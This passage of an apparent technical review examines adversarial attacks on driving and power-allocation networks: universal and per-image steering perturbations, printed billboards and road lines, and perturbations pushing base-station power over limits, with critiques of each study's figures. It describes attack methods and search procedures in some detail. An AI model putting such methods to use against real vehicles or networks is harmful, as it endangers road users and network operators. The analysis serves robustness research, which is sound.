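The training rule is a more likely explanation. Once the model steers the chosen way on a frame, training stops pushing that frame's prediction further, even if much of the budget remains. Steering angles are usually small, so a small shift is often enough to change their sign. Deng and colleagues report that a model that always predicted zero would have a root mean square error of only 0.21 on Udacity's recordings of real roads. If angles in the simulator are similar, a pattern that shifts them by 0.1 to 0.2 would change the sign of many of them, and most of a budget of 8 would go unused.

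The size of the updates supports the same conclusion. With the published settings, one gradient step can add at most 0.002 to the length of U. A pattern that uses the full budget of 8 at every value has a length of about 3,135, so reaching it takes at least 1.5 million steps, even if they all point in the same direction. Over 500 passes, that is more than 3,000 steps per pass, and frames that already steer the chosen way contribute no steps.

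Two other results fit this explanation, though neither proves it. The first version of the attack limited the overall length of U to 10 instead of limiting each number, and it still produced deviations of 0.10 to the left and 0.11 to the right, close to the later plateau. Deng and colleagues attacked three networks, including one of NVIDIA's design, and the success rate of their universal perturbation stayed steady for thresholds below 0.3, which suggests that most of its shifts were at least that large. One pattern can therefore probably shift such a network's output by much more than 0.13, at least under the budget they used.

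The simplest test would be to measure the trained patterns. If the budget went unused, the patterns for ε = 2, 4 and 8 should be nearly the same size, with few entries at the limit.

A more decisive test would retrain the pattern to push the average steering angle as far as possible, without stopping when the sign changes, using the same driving record and budgets and enough steps to reach the limit. If the deviation then kept growing with ε, the stopping rule would be the cause. If it still levelled off with most of the pattern's entries at the limit, the network would be responding less to larger patterns. *Attacking End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2023) provides the trained network, the attack code and a link to the simulator, so other researchers could run both tests.

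The effect of a per-image attack can also level off if the measure has a ceiling. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacked newer driving models that choose a path from a fixed list of candidates. For one model with 8,192 candidates, the collision rate rose from 30% at ε = 2/255 to 54% at 16/255, and was still 54% at 32/255. A larger ε can't make the model choose a path outside its list, and a scene with a collision counts only once. Neither limit applies to the average deviation of a steering angle.

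The per-image figures for large budgets also overstate the effect on the car, because the wheels can't turn past their limit. A deviation of 2.4 is larger than the full steering range, which runs from −1 to 1.

### Speed

The per-image attack ran at 20 to 30 frames per second on a laptop processor that was also running the simulator, and at 600 to 700 on a graphics card. The fixed perturbation needs only 153,600 additions per frame, which take negligible time.

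A fixed pattern saves the most computing time when the alternative is a slow per-image method. Chernikova and colleagues used an optimisation that searches for the smallest effective change to each image. For two networks that choose between left, straight and right, it took about 5 and 25 seconds per image, during which a car would travel a long way. FGSM, by contrast, is fast enough for live use on an ordinary laptop, so an attacker who chooses the fixed pattern instead saves only a little computing time and gives up about three quarters of the effect at ε = 1.

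Wu and colleagues also justify the fixed pattern by arguing that an attacker may not have access to the live images and gradients. This argument is more convincing for gradients than for images because, as with the engine windows, a program that can alter the input can normally read it too. Computing a gradient also requires a working copy of the network during the drive, whereas with a fixed pattern the attacker needs that copy only beforehand.

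They tested each pattern only on the network used to train it, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether the patterns transfer to other networks.

### What happened to the car

Under the per-image attack at ε = 1, the car left the road within several seconds. The fixed perturbation had a weaker effect that depended on the road. The left pattern made right turns difficult and the right pattern made left turns difficult, so the car became hard to control in sharp corners. According to the paper's conclusion, the "image-agnostic attack" takes the car out of its lane within seconds, but this is probably a slip for the per-image attack, for which the results section reports that outcome.

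Wu and Ruan had expected live driving to change the effect of an attack in two opposite ways. A small steering error can cause an accident at a critical moment, but the network may also steer back when the car goes off course.

A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose the network steers back by 0.2 for every metre the car drifts from the centre of its lane. A constant steering error of 0.11 moves the car sideways until the correction balances it at 0.11 / 0.2 = 0.55 metres, and the car then continues straight. An error of 0.48 would balance only at 2.4 metres, but the middle of the car leaves a 3.5-metre-wide lane at 1.75 metres. A real network may also stop correcting properly that far from the centre, because its training images show few cars there.

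In this example, the weaker push makes the car drive off centre, and one about four times as strong makes it leave the lane. On a sharp corner, where the car may already be close to the edge, an extra half metre could cause an accident. An offline test with Deng and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 would count a shift of 0.11 as a failed attack wherever it occurred.

Wu and colleagues give precise figures for the shift on each frame, but they only describe these outcomes and show them in a video. They do not count crashes, measure the distance from the lane centre or report how many drives they ran. The network controls only the steering, whereas Zhang and colleagues attack steering and acceleration together in *UniAda*.

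Other researchers had already measured such consequences. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) reports lane violations and crashes in the CARLA driving simulator, though its attacks used visible patterns.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) report in *AD²* that closed-loop tests were still rare in this field. They attacked the cameras of two more advanced driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1.1-kilometre route in CARLA. Their main measure is a driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light.

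None of their three attacks is a universal perturbation, but the results show that average deviation can stay nearly the same while driving gets much worse. One attack slightly changed every frame to make the system detect objects that were not there. At ε = 8, Transfuser's average distance from the lane centre rose only from 0.23 to 0.26 metres, but its driving score fell from 100 to 5.4. Given the penalty factors, that score corresponds to five collisions with other vehicles and running one red light.

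An attack does not need to alter every frame either. When Sahu and colleagues blurred every eleventh frame, about two per second, Transfuser's score fell to 36, which corresponds to two collisions with vehicles.

Their scores also vary too erratically for one route to be enough. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored 100 under several versions of an attack that simulates electromagnetic interference. A convincing test of a fixed perturbation would need the same large number of drives with the perturbation, with random noise and with unaltered images.

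## One pattern for a whole drive: digital perturbations and printed signs

The *UniAda* attack uses one perturbation across a whole video to shift a driving model's steering and acceleration together. Zhang and colleagues published it in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* in 2024 and posted a preprint in April 2026. On one of three models, it moved the predicted steering angle by more than 3.5° in 96.3% of images. However, they tested each perturbation on the same 15 to 66 frames they had used to compute it, so the result does not show what the perturbation would do on another drive. A pattern printed on a roadside sign has to work on new drives, because no car passes a sign twice in exactly the same way.

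### Computing one perturbation for one video

The attacker first chooses a direction for each output. In the published tests this was always further right and faster. For a frame x, the loss for output i (steering or acceleration) is

L_i = (1/β) · exp(−d_i · [m_i(x + U) − m_i(x)] / β)

Here m_i is the model's prediction, d_i is +1 or −1 depending on the chosen direction, and β is 2. The loss falls as the prediction moves in the chosen direction and rises if it moves the other way. Unlike the squared shift, this loss has a usable gradient at the clean image.

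The exponential gives more weight to frames whose steering has barely shifted, but with β = 2 the difference is slight. A frame that has already shifted by 0.4, on a steering scale from −1 to 1, still gets 82% of the weight of an unshifted one. The search therefore keeps trying to increase the shift in every frame. The earlier attack on the NVIDIA network stopped doing this once the steering changed sign, which is probably why it plateaued.

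The search builds up U as follows.

1. Start with U = 0 and give steering and acceleration a weight of 0.5 each.
2. Pick five frames at random, add U to each, and calculate the weighted sum of the two losses.
3. Average the five gradients, which partly cancel where the frames disagree.
4. If the average gradient is very small, scale it up to a minimum length. Move U a short step against it and clip every entry to ±ε.
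5. Adjust the two weights.
6. Continue until the search has gone through the whole video 250 times.

The weights matter because one output may be much easier to shift than the other, and its gradient would then dominate U. For each output, the adaptive weighting scheme divides the current loss by the starting loss. It then divides this ratio by the average ratio of the two outputs to get q_i. The target length for that output's weighted gradient is

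target_i = average gradient length × q_i¹⁰

and the scheme moves the weight to bring the actual length closer to the target. Suppose the steering loss is still at 99% of its starting value while the acceleration loss has fallen to 81%. The average is 90%, so q is 1.1 for steering and 0.9 for acceleration. Raised to the tenth power, these become 2.59 and 0.35, so steering should now have about seven times as much influence on U as acceleration.

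In one simulated video, the attack at first changed acceleration quickly but barely changed steering. The scheme then moved weight to steering, and the weights settled after about 600 steps. The acceleration error still grew a little after that, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that part of the pattern serves both goals.

### Results on 14 videos

Two of the attacked models, CILR and CILRS, learned to drive by imitating an expert in the CARLA simulator. Their designs are nearly the same, but CILRS also learns to predict the car's speed. The third, MotionTransformer, learned from recordings of real roads. It also receives optical flow, a map of how things move between images. The attack left the optical flow unchanged.

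The experiments used seven videos for each model, simulated ones for CILR and CILRS and real ones for MotionTransformer. The table gives averages over the seven videos, with ε on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The columns marked "equal" give results for a variant that keeps both weights at 0.5.

| Model | ε | Steering shift | Steering shift, equal | Speed shift (km/h) | Speed shift, equal (km/h) | Images shifted over 3.5° | Images shifted over 28° |
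|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 2 | 29.2° | 22.2° | 22.3 | 21.9 | 96.3% | 45.4% |
| CILR | 2 | 25.6° | 22.6° | 19.6 | 17.4 | 90.5% | 45.1% |
| MotionTransformer | 5 | 3.54° | 3.08° | 11.0 | 1.13 | 33.5% | 5.3% |

The 96.3% belongs to CILRS alone and to the lowest of four thresholds. All these figures measure the shift from the clean prediction.

The speed figures are acceleration commands that Zhang and colleagues converted into km/h. No car changed speed, because the frames came from recordings. The steering angles also appear to be converted, since the upper thresholds of 14°, 21° and 28° are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of 70°, the usual full steering lock in CARLA. If so, 29.2° is about 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, more than three times the plateau of the fixed attack on the NVIDIA network.

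On real roads the effect on steering was small. The average shift was 3.54°, not much larger than MotionTransformer's usual error on its validation data, which works out to about 2.6° (root mean square). The 5.3% of images where steering shifted by more than 28° account for at least 1.5° of that average, and on five of the seven videos the average shift was below 3°.

These results don't show how the shift grows with ε, since Zhang and colleagues never varied ε for the same model. They chose the values 2 and 5 based on how visible the changes were. The model attacked with the larger ε shifted far less, but it also had a different design, different videos and a second input that the attack could not alter.

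The weighting scheme made its largest difference to MotionTransformer's acceleration. With equal weights, the attack slowed the car on three of the seven videos, while with adaptive weights it sped the car up on all seven. On CILRS, adaptive weighting added 7° of steering but only 0.4 km/h of speed, and the speed difference was not statistically significant. The significance tests compare five repeated searches on the same videos, so they show that the scheme reliably finds stronger patterns for those videos, but not that it works better on driving in general.

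The search appears to have stopped well short of the strongest possible pattern. When Zhang and colleagues attacked only the steering of CILRS, they reached 23.7°, less than the 29.2° they reached by attacking both outputs. They conclude that the two goals help each other, but the joint pattern was also available to the steering-only search at the same budget, so that search did not find the best steering pattern. The true limit at ε = 2 must be at least 29.2° and may be much higher.

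The same logic casts doubt on the results for some of the rival attacks. A well-run attack that computes a separate perturbation for every image should match or beat any fixed pattern, but the per-image attack FGSM shifted CILRS by only 1.0° and a stronger per-image method by 16.6°, compared with 29.2° for the fixed pattern. These low figures probably reflect how the rival attacks were set up. There is also no random-noise control, but if FGSM used its full budget, its 1.0° shift makes it unlikely that perturbation size alone explains the 29.2°.

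The closest rival was DeepManeuver, which von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum published in 2023. It computes a patch for a chosen surface, such as a billboard, to steer a simulated car off its path. It shifted CILRS by 22.6° and CILR by 17.0°, but MotionTransformer by only 0.61°, and on four of the seven real videos it pushed the steering the wrong way. To compare the methods fairly, Zhang and colleagues let each one change the whole image of a recorded video. DeepManeuver's developers designed it for a live simulator, so these results are little evidence of how well it works there.

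### Universal over one recording

Universal perturbations usually have to work on new inputs from the same source, as those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did on new photographs. Zhang and colleagues explicitly define the term more narrowly, taking the "distribution" to be the set of frames in one driving scenario. Their search formula sums the loss over all frames of a video, and their formulas for the average shift and success rate use the same frames. They report no test of a perturbation on a different video.

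This matters because a pattern can score well on its own frames even if the frames have nothing in common. A rough estimate, not taken from any published study, shows how. Suppose the gradients of N frames are unrelated but similar in size, and each pixel of U follows the sign of their sum. Any single frame's gradient then agrees with that sign slightly more often than chance, because it is part of the sum. Over tens of thousands of pixels, this small advantage adds up to a dependable shift of about

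1/√N

of what a perturbation made for that frame alone would achieve. On a new frame with an unrelated gradient, the average shift is zero.

For a video of 18 frames, 1/√N is 24%, and for 66 frames it is 12%. For the 10,000 photographs that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, it is 1%, so a pattern that fools a network on most of them has to rely on something the photographs share. UniAda's patterns probably rely on shared features too, since neighbouring frames of a video look much alike. But we can't tell from scores on the training frames whether a pattern relies on shared features or has been fitted to each frame.

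The difference determines whether the method is useful to an attacker, because someone who already had every frame of the coming drive could compute a separate, stronger perturbation for each one. UniAda doesn't have this problem when it is used to test a model for weaknesses, because a tester has the recordings.

A convincing test would compute the pattern on six videos and measure its effect on the seventh. Even computing it on the first half of a video and testing it on the second half would help. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so others could run both tests.

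Zhang and colleagues also tested their CILRS perturbations on CILR, using the same videos. UniAda shifted the steering more than two rival methods on six of the seven videos, but they describe the transfer of all three as weak. This is surprising because the two networks are so similar and learned from the same data. In the turbofan experiment, by contrast, patterns transferred almost completely between two different recurrent networks. Fitting a pattern to a few dozen frames may do little to steer it toward features that both networks have learned, but confirming this would require a test with more frames.

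### A billboard that a car drives past

A printed pattern is fixed in the world, but the change it makes to the camera image is not fixed. As the car approaches, the sign grows, moves sideways and changes shape. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, wrote this as a search for one printed pattern Δ that maximises the total steering error

Σ_i L(f(x_i + p_i(Δ)), A_i)

where A_i is the correct angle for frame i and p_i projects the print onto the place where the billboard appears in that frame.

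They first filmed a billboard of a single colour with contrasting corners. The corners show where the billboard is in each frame, and the colour shows how light and camera alter the print. For each frame, the method finds the billboard pixels that most influence steering and proposes changes to them. The proposed values for the same spot often differ between frames, so the method chooses a value by a fixed rule, such as taking the strongest proposal. It usually keeps an update only if it increases the total error, and it avoids colours that a printer can't reproduce.

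On recorded videos, the average steering error reached 41.93° in the worst case, but the scoring again used the same frames as the training. The physical test was stricter. Zhou and colleagues drove past a 6 by 4 foot (about 1.8 by 1.2 metre) billboard three times at 10 mph, along slightly different paths, and computed a pattern from the videos. They then printed the pattern and filmed a new drive at 20 mph. The table compares the average shift expected from the training videos with the shift on the new drive.

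| Light | Intended direction | Expected shift | Shift on the new drive | Share that survived | Frames shifted over 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 38% | 32% |
| Sunny | right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 77% | 19% |
| Cloudy | left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 50% | 0% |
| Cloudy | right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 56% | 26% |
| Dusk | left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 63% | 100% |
| Dusk | right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 32% | 0% |

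All six patterns pushed the steering the intended way, which is good evidence that a printed pattern can work on frames it was not trained on. But the measured shifts were between a quarter and two thirds smaller than expected, even on the same road, past the same billboard and with the same network. Zhou and colleagues describe them as in many cases only slightly smaller. Printing and new viewpoints both contribute to this loss, so it doesn't measure overfitting alone, but it is a reason not to treat UniAda's 29.2° as a forecast for a new drive.

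The 19.8° threshold may also make the result look more dangerous than it is. Zhou and colleagues chose it because a car travelling at 20 mph and 19.8° off course moves one metre sideways in a third of a second. However, the Udacity recordings in their study give the angle of the steering wheel. If their network predicts that angle, a 19.8° error would turn the front wheels of a typical car by only about a fifteenth as much. A car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres would then drift about 4 centimetres in the same time, so the error would have to last much longer to take the car out of its lane.

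No car steered itself in this experiment. A person drove, and the network processed the video afterwards.

### A sign that looks ordinary

The DeepBillboard patterns were conspicuous. In *PhysGAN* (2020), Kong, Guo and colleagues tried to hide the attack in an ordinary advertisement with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator draws a new version of the sign, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish it from the original. A second term in the generator's loss rewards steering errors on a short video with the new sign inserted. Zhang and colleagues later adapted this term for UniAda.

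In the physical test, the researchers printed altered advertisements for Apple and McDonald's and drove past them. The steering error peaked at 19.17° on the last of 20 frames, although the paper's introduction reports an average error of up to 19.17°. The published frame-by-frame errors average 7.2° for the Apple sign and 4.8° for the McDonald's sign. Most of the effect came when the sign was close. The Apple sign's average error rose from 3.2° over the first ten frames to 11.2° over the last ten. With the original signs, the error never exceeded 2.2°.

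A sign covered with random noise also had little effect. For two of the three networks, though, the reported mean squared error under noise is larger than the square of the largest error, which is impossible. Some of the control figures must therefore be wrong, but all of them are far below those for the altered sign.

To imitate a self-driving car, Kong and colleagues asked a person to drive at 5 mph and copy the calculated steering errors by hand. With the adversarial sign, the car reached the kerb after ten seconds and strayed up to 1.5 metres from its path, compared with 0.29 metres for random noise and 0.47 metres for the original sign. The car strayed further with the harmless original than with the noise, which suggests how imprecise this method is. Kong and colleagues don't report how many times they repeated each drive. They trained the steering network on drives past the same sign,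 so a network trained on other roads might react differently.

### Black lines on the road

*Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019) used much simpler patterns and tested them while the model was driving. The researchers painted one or two black lines across the road in the CARLA simulator and recorded whether the car left its lane or crashed. The attack needs no gradients. They tried many positions, angles and gaps between lines, ran the simulator for each, and kept the lines that did the most harm.

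Right turns were the easiest to disrupt and straight roads among the hardest. In one right turn, the lines changed the model's steering output from +0.58 (right) to −0.18 (left). Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest activity back to the pixels that caused it and found that the painted lines stood out much as the kerb does in an ordinary left turn. They concluded that the network had probably mistaken the lines for a kerb and steered away from them.

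A pair of parallel lines has only three adjustable numbers, while a pattern covering a whole image has many thousands. Three numbers can't be fitted separately to each of the 60 to 100 frames in a run, so the lines must exploit something that many frames share. Some lines also caused violations with a second driving model, trained by trial and error instead of imitation. But the search picked the most harmful lines for each turn, so the results don't show how dangerous the same lines would be elsewhere.

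The extended study, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, compared three goals for the search. The table shows the outcomes for two of them, maximising total steering in one direction and maximising the frame-by-frame difference from normal steering, with 600 simulated drives for each combination of turn and goal.

| Road | Outcome | Goal: total steering | Goal: difference from normal |
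|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | collision | 9.5% | 95.2% |
| Straight | no violation | 99% | 22.7% |
| Left turn | entered the opposite lane | 81.8% | 99.8% |

Total steering is a poor goal in a closed loop because the model corrects itself. A car that swerves left and then steers back right can have almost the same total as one that never left its lane. These percentages come from drives that the search selected for harm, so they don't estimate how often a randomly painted line would cause a crash.

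The study also tested attacks meant to divert cars at junctions onto a different road without any violation. This was much harder. The attacks succeeded 25.9% of the time at making a car go straight instead of right, and never at making it turn left instead of going straight.

### What the rest of the car does with a wrong prediction

The networks above turn an image directly into a steering command. Larger driving systems process the network's prediction further, which can make an attack stronger or weaker.

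In *WIP* (2021), a work-in-progress paper, Liang, Jiao and colleagues placed a printed patch on a simulated road and ran the whole lane-keeping system of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. OpenPilot combines the detected lane lines with a path predicted by its network, and it relies more on the path when confidence in the lines is low. The patch bent the path and also lowered confidence in the lines, which strengthened the attack because the system then gave more weight to the wrong path. The car drifted more than a metre, into the opposite lane, and returned once it had passed the patch. It still left its lane when the attacker could alter only 30% of the patch's pixels, but not when the limit was 10%.

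More recent systems stopped a similar attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested printed patches in the CARLA simulator against TCP, NEAT and Rails, three complete driving systems from a public competition. They computed each patch from several drives through a chosen location, then let the unmodified system drive through that location again.

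Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three systems. With TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor one computed without correcting for the simulator's lighting stopped the car, and three repetitions gave the same result. For the final patches, the researchers had switched off realistic lighting, which made the attack easier than it would be on a real road.

Patches that were meant to steer the car out of its lane failed, even though they fooled the networks. TCP and NEAT predict a series of points for the car to follow, and a controller turns these into steering commands. If the points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, a fixed rule steers towards the target instead. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP, the car left its lane. The rule alone makes a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. NEAT stayed in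 its lane even without the rule, probably because of how its controller works.

UniAda's 96.3% result came from CILRS, a 2019 model that outputs its controls directly. A large steering shift in such a model may matter much less in a system that checks the result against GPS. However, the success of the stopping patches supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to attack speed as well as steering, although they tested acceleration and not braking.

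The newest evidence comes from Bouzidi and colleagues, who also tested universal printed patches on planners that choose a complete path. On a single recorded drive, the most resistant model, GTRS-AUG, lost 10.2% of its score. Averaged over many drives, a related model, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3%, although perturbations of the whole image harmed it badly. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the small loss to the limits of a universal patch and warn against taking it for general robustness. One would expect a patch to weaken when it has to work on more drives, but these figures don't prove it because they come from different models. Their benchmark, NAVSIM, uses recorded images that don't change when the car takes a different path, so it can't be used to test whether a planner would recover after the first mistake.

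## Transmit power in a mobile network: a test against an unseen model

Wu and colleagues compared a fixed perturbation with a per-input attack and random noise, but only on the steering network they had built the perturbation for. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation*, Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison on another regression task. They also tested how well fixed perturbations built on a second network transfer to the target network.

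Their networks set the transmit power of mobile base stations. This task is outside safety-critical sensing and prognostics, and it is relevant here only because it compares attacks computed on the target network with attacks computed on another. Fixed perturbations pushed the output over a power limit for up to 60% of inputs when the team computed them on the target, and for up to 40% when the team computed them on the other network.

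### From phone positions to transmit power

The neural networks come from *Deep Learning Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (Sanguinetti, Zappone and Debbah, 2018). "Massive MIMO" means a base station uses many antennas, here 100, to serve several phones at once. The simulation has four square cells, each 250 metres wide, with a base station in the middle and five phones. Giving one phone more power improves its signal but increases interference for the others. Conventional optimisation can find the best division of power, but the phones may have moved by the time it finishes. A trained neural network gives an approximate answer almost at once.

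The input is the two position coordinates of each of the 20 phones, or 40 numbers in all. Each cell has its own neural network, which outputs the power for each of its five phones and the total of those powers. Positions are enough because the simulation leaves out obstacles that would weaken the signal more in some places than in others.

Millán Santos and colleagues attacked a small network with about 7,000 weights, using a larger one with about 202,000 as the surrogate. They tested both with two ways of aiming the antennas. Simple aiming (maximum ratio) makes each phone's own signal as strong as possible, while interference-aware aiming (M-MMSE) also limits interference with other phones.

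### A threshold set by a physical limit

A base station may transmit at most 500 milliwatts (mW) in total, so an attack succeeds if the five predicted powers add up to more than that. This threshold comes from the power limit itself, whereas the testers had to choose the 10% overestimate for engines and the deviation of 0.3 for steering. It also stays the same when the phones move, although the best division of power changes.

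A success rate based on the 500 mW limit doesn't measure the size of the error, because a total of 501 mW counts the same as one of 900 mW. It also depends on how close the clean predictions are to the limit. A network that predicts 499 mW needs a rise of 0.2% to fail, and one that predicts 480 mW needs a rise of 4.2%. Millán Santos and colleagues say interference-aware networks are easier to attack because their clean totals are much closer to 500 mW.

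Clean predictions sometimes exceed the limit too. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (Sahay, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports clean rates of 4.6% to 9.2% on the same data. These rates are surprisingly low, because the paper gives the correct total as exactly 500 mW, and an unbiased network would then exceed the limit about half the time. The training loss may explain this, since it squares the error relative to the correct power, which favours low predictions. If a phone is equally likely to need 80 or 120 mW, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 92 mW, below the average of 100 mW.

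Millán Santos and colleagues tested only on 500 inputs for which both networks stay within the limit without an attack. The clean rate is therefore zero, and none of the attack's successes are due to a network's ordinary error.

### Finding the main direction of many gradients

The team built some fixed perturbations by accumulate-and-clip, as in the turbofan attack, and others with a principal-component method adapted from Sadeghi and Larsson's *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018).

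1. Pick 1,500 inputs at random from the training data.
2. For each input, compute the gradient g_i of the cell's predicted total power.
3. Find the direction v, of length 1, that maximises Σ (g_i · v)².
4. Keep only the sign of each of the 40 entries in v and multiply by the budget: U = ε · sign(v).

If the gradients mostly point the same way, v is close to their average direction and U is close to the best fixed perturbation in the linear approximation. If they form two groups pointing in opposite directions, v still lies along the same line, but U raises the total for one group and lowers it for the other.

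The squares in step 3 are the same for v and −v, so a principal direction has no sign of its own. Suppose three inputs have gradients (2, 1), (3, 1) and (−1, 1). The method gives v ≈ (0.95, 0.31) or its exact opposite. With ε = 0.1, the first shifts the three outputs by +0.3, +0.4 and 0, and the second by −0.3, −0.4 and 0. An attacker who wants a higher total therefore has to try both.

The perturbation's sign mattered less for Sadeghi and Larsson's classifier, where a push in either direction can change the label. The algorithm that Millán Santos and colleagues published for attacking power allocation has no step for choosing the sign, but they repeated the construction about 50 times with new random samples and kept the best result. This would discard perturbations with the wrong sign as long as some runs produced the right one.

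*Practical Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Driven Power Allocation in a Distributed MIMO Network* (Tuna, Kadan and Karaçay, 2023) later added the missing check by trying both signs and comparing the results. As printed, the rule selects the sign that gives users the higher total data rate. This is probably a slip, since the attacker wants to lower that rate.

Gradients should be less likely to agree in this task than in engine prognostics. The simulated phones are spread evenly around base stations in a symmetrical grid, so moving a phone one metre east should raise the correct total about as often as it lowers it. A neural network that predicted this total perfectly would have an average gradient of zero.

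A success rate of 60% nevertheless requires some agreement across inputs. Every test input starts within the limit, so the attack succeeds only if it raises the total. A pattern that raised the total for half of the inputs and lowered it for the other half could succeed on at most 50%. The attacked network must therefore have learned a bias that is not part of the task. The unseen network's 40% is below 50%, so it can be explained without such a bias.

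### Fixed, per-input and random perturbations

Millán Santos and colleagues tested seven budgets: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. They plot the success rates for each budget but give numbers only for the highest rates. PGD and a similar per-input attack did best. All the per-input attacks beat the fixed perturbations, and the principal-component method beat accumulate-and-clip, both on the attacked network and in transfer. With interference-aware aiming, fixed perturbations also did much better than random changes.

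*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) gives exact figures for per-input attacks on networks of the same two designs. Its random-noise control perturbs every coordinate by the full ε.

| Network | Antenna aiming | ε | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | simple | 0.3 | 2% | 46% |
| Small | simple | 0.4 | 5% | 67% |
| Small | interference-aware | 0.2 | 7% | 63% |
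| Small | interference-aware | 0.3 | – | 85% |
| Large | simple | 0.1 | 4% | 47% |
| Large | simple | 0.2 | 9% | 85% |
| Large | interference-aware | 0.2 | 8% | 90% |

The abstract gives 86% as the highest rate, although the results section reports 90%.

On the small network, PGD reached 67% with simple aiming and a budget of 0.4, and 85% with interference-aware aiming and a budget of 0.3. The fixed perturbations did not exceed 60% at any budget up to 1. An attacker who doesn't use the phones' positions therefore loses much of the effect.

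The larger network was easier to attack, although it predicts power more accurately. This may be only because its clean totals are closer to the limit, as with interference-aware aiming. Measuring the average rise in milliwatts would show whether it is also more sensitive.

### Transfer from the larger network

*Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2022) tested how per-input attacks transfer between the two designs. Perturbations computed on the large network succeeded on fewer than 10% of inputs to the small one at budgets up to 0.3, hardly better than random noise. From the small network to the large one, gradient-based attacks with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on about 45% of inputs with simple aiming and 20% to 30% with interference-aware aiming. In the 2021 study, this kind of interference-aware attack succeeded on only 11%, the same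 as random noise, so these figures can vary a lot between experiments.

Millán Santos and colleagues transferred their fixed perturbations from the large network to the small one, the direction in which per-input attacks had almost failed. Their 40% rate fits the suggestion from the turbofan experiment that fixed patterns transfer better than per-input ones. But that is the highest rate over budgets up to 1, while the per-input figure covers budgets only up to 0.3. They did not transfer per-input attacks at the same budgets, which would have settled the question.

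They also tried only one surrogate, which has the same number of layers as the target, was trained on the same 329,000 examples and differs mainly in size. An attacker without the operator's training data would probably do worse, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse.

### How far the phones move

The two studies by Manoj and colleagues treat ε as a distance in metres, so a budget of 0.2 moves each phone by 20 centimetres along each axis, or 28 centimetres in total. The 2022 study keeps ε below 0.5 so that the shift stays within ordinary GPS error.

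Sahay and colleagues normalise the positions before adding the perturbation, so one unit of ε equals one standard deviation, about 145 metres. A budget of 0.2 moves a phone by 41 metres, and a budget of 1 moves it by 205 metres, almost the width of a cell.

The random-noise results suggest that the earlier studies also used normalised positions, although the papers don't state this. In the 2021 study, random shifts with ε = 0.4 pushed the large network over the limit for 22% of inputs with simple aiming. If these shifts were only 57 centimetres long, the 20 phones would still be in ordinary places, and the rate should not be much above the 6% that Sahay and colleagues measured on clean inputs for the same design. On the normalised scale, each phone would move 58 metres along each axis. Many would then be outside their own cell, where the network had no training examples.

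If Millán Santos and colleagues used the same scale, their highest budgets are far too large to be mistaken for GPS error. According to the 2022 study, a base station might detect large shifts by independently estimating the phones' rough locations.

### The best of 50 runs

For each cell, Millán Santos and colleagues ran each construction about 50 times and kept the perturbation that produced the most outputs over the limit. They computed the perturbations from training inputs but don't say which inputs they used to pick the best one. If they used the 500 test inputs, the reported rates are somewhat too high.

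Luck alone could exaggerate the result only slightly. A rate of 60% measured on 500 inputs has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If all 50 perturbations were equally good, the luckiest would look about 5 points better than average, or less if the runs shared the same test inputs, as they would here.

How the team picked the best perturbation matters more for the transfer result. An attacker who can't use the target would have to pick it by its effect on the surrogate. If they picked the one that worked best on the target, the 40% is for an attacker who can observe the target's outputs for 50 candidates. The description of the method doesn't specify this either.

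For both constructions, success rates varied by only about ±3% with the number of inputs used to build the perturbation, so the team concludes that a few samples are enough. This is plausible for the principal-component method because it only has to get 40 signs right. *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples* (Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam, 2020) had already described how to build universal attacks from small samples.

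### Construction times

The table gives the computing time per cell.

| Attack | Type | Seconds per cell |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | per-input | 2 |
| PGD | per-input | 95 |
| Principal component | fixed | 358 |
| Accumulate-and-clip | fixed | 2,886 |

Fixed perturbations take a long time to compute, but the attacker computes them only once, in advance. The times for the per-input attacks probably cover all 500 test inputs, which would mean 4 milliseconds per input for FGSM and 0.19 seconds for PGD. If so, the principal-component method would take less total computing time than PGD after about 1,900 inputs, and less than FGSM after about 87,000.

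The 358 seconds also seem to include all 50 runs. Each run needs 1,500 gradients, so 50 runs need 75,000, which would take about 308 seconds at FGSM's speed. One run would then take about 7 seconds, so an attacker who checked the sign directly could save most of that time.

FGSM is fast enough for live use. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 12 centimetres in the 4 milliseconds FGSM takes, but almost 6 metres while PGD computes. Millán Santos and colleagues justify the fixed perturbation by arguing that it would be hard to locate every phone precisely, but an attacker inside the operator's software could read the positions, as in the engine and steering cases.

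### Later work on power allocation

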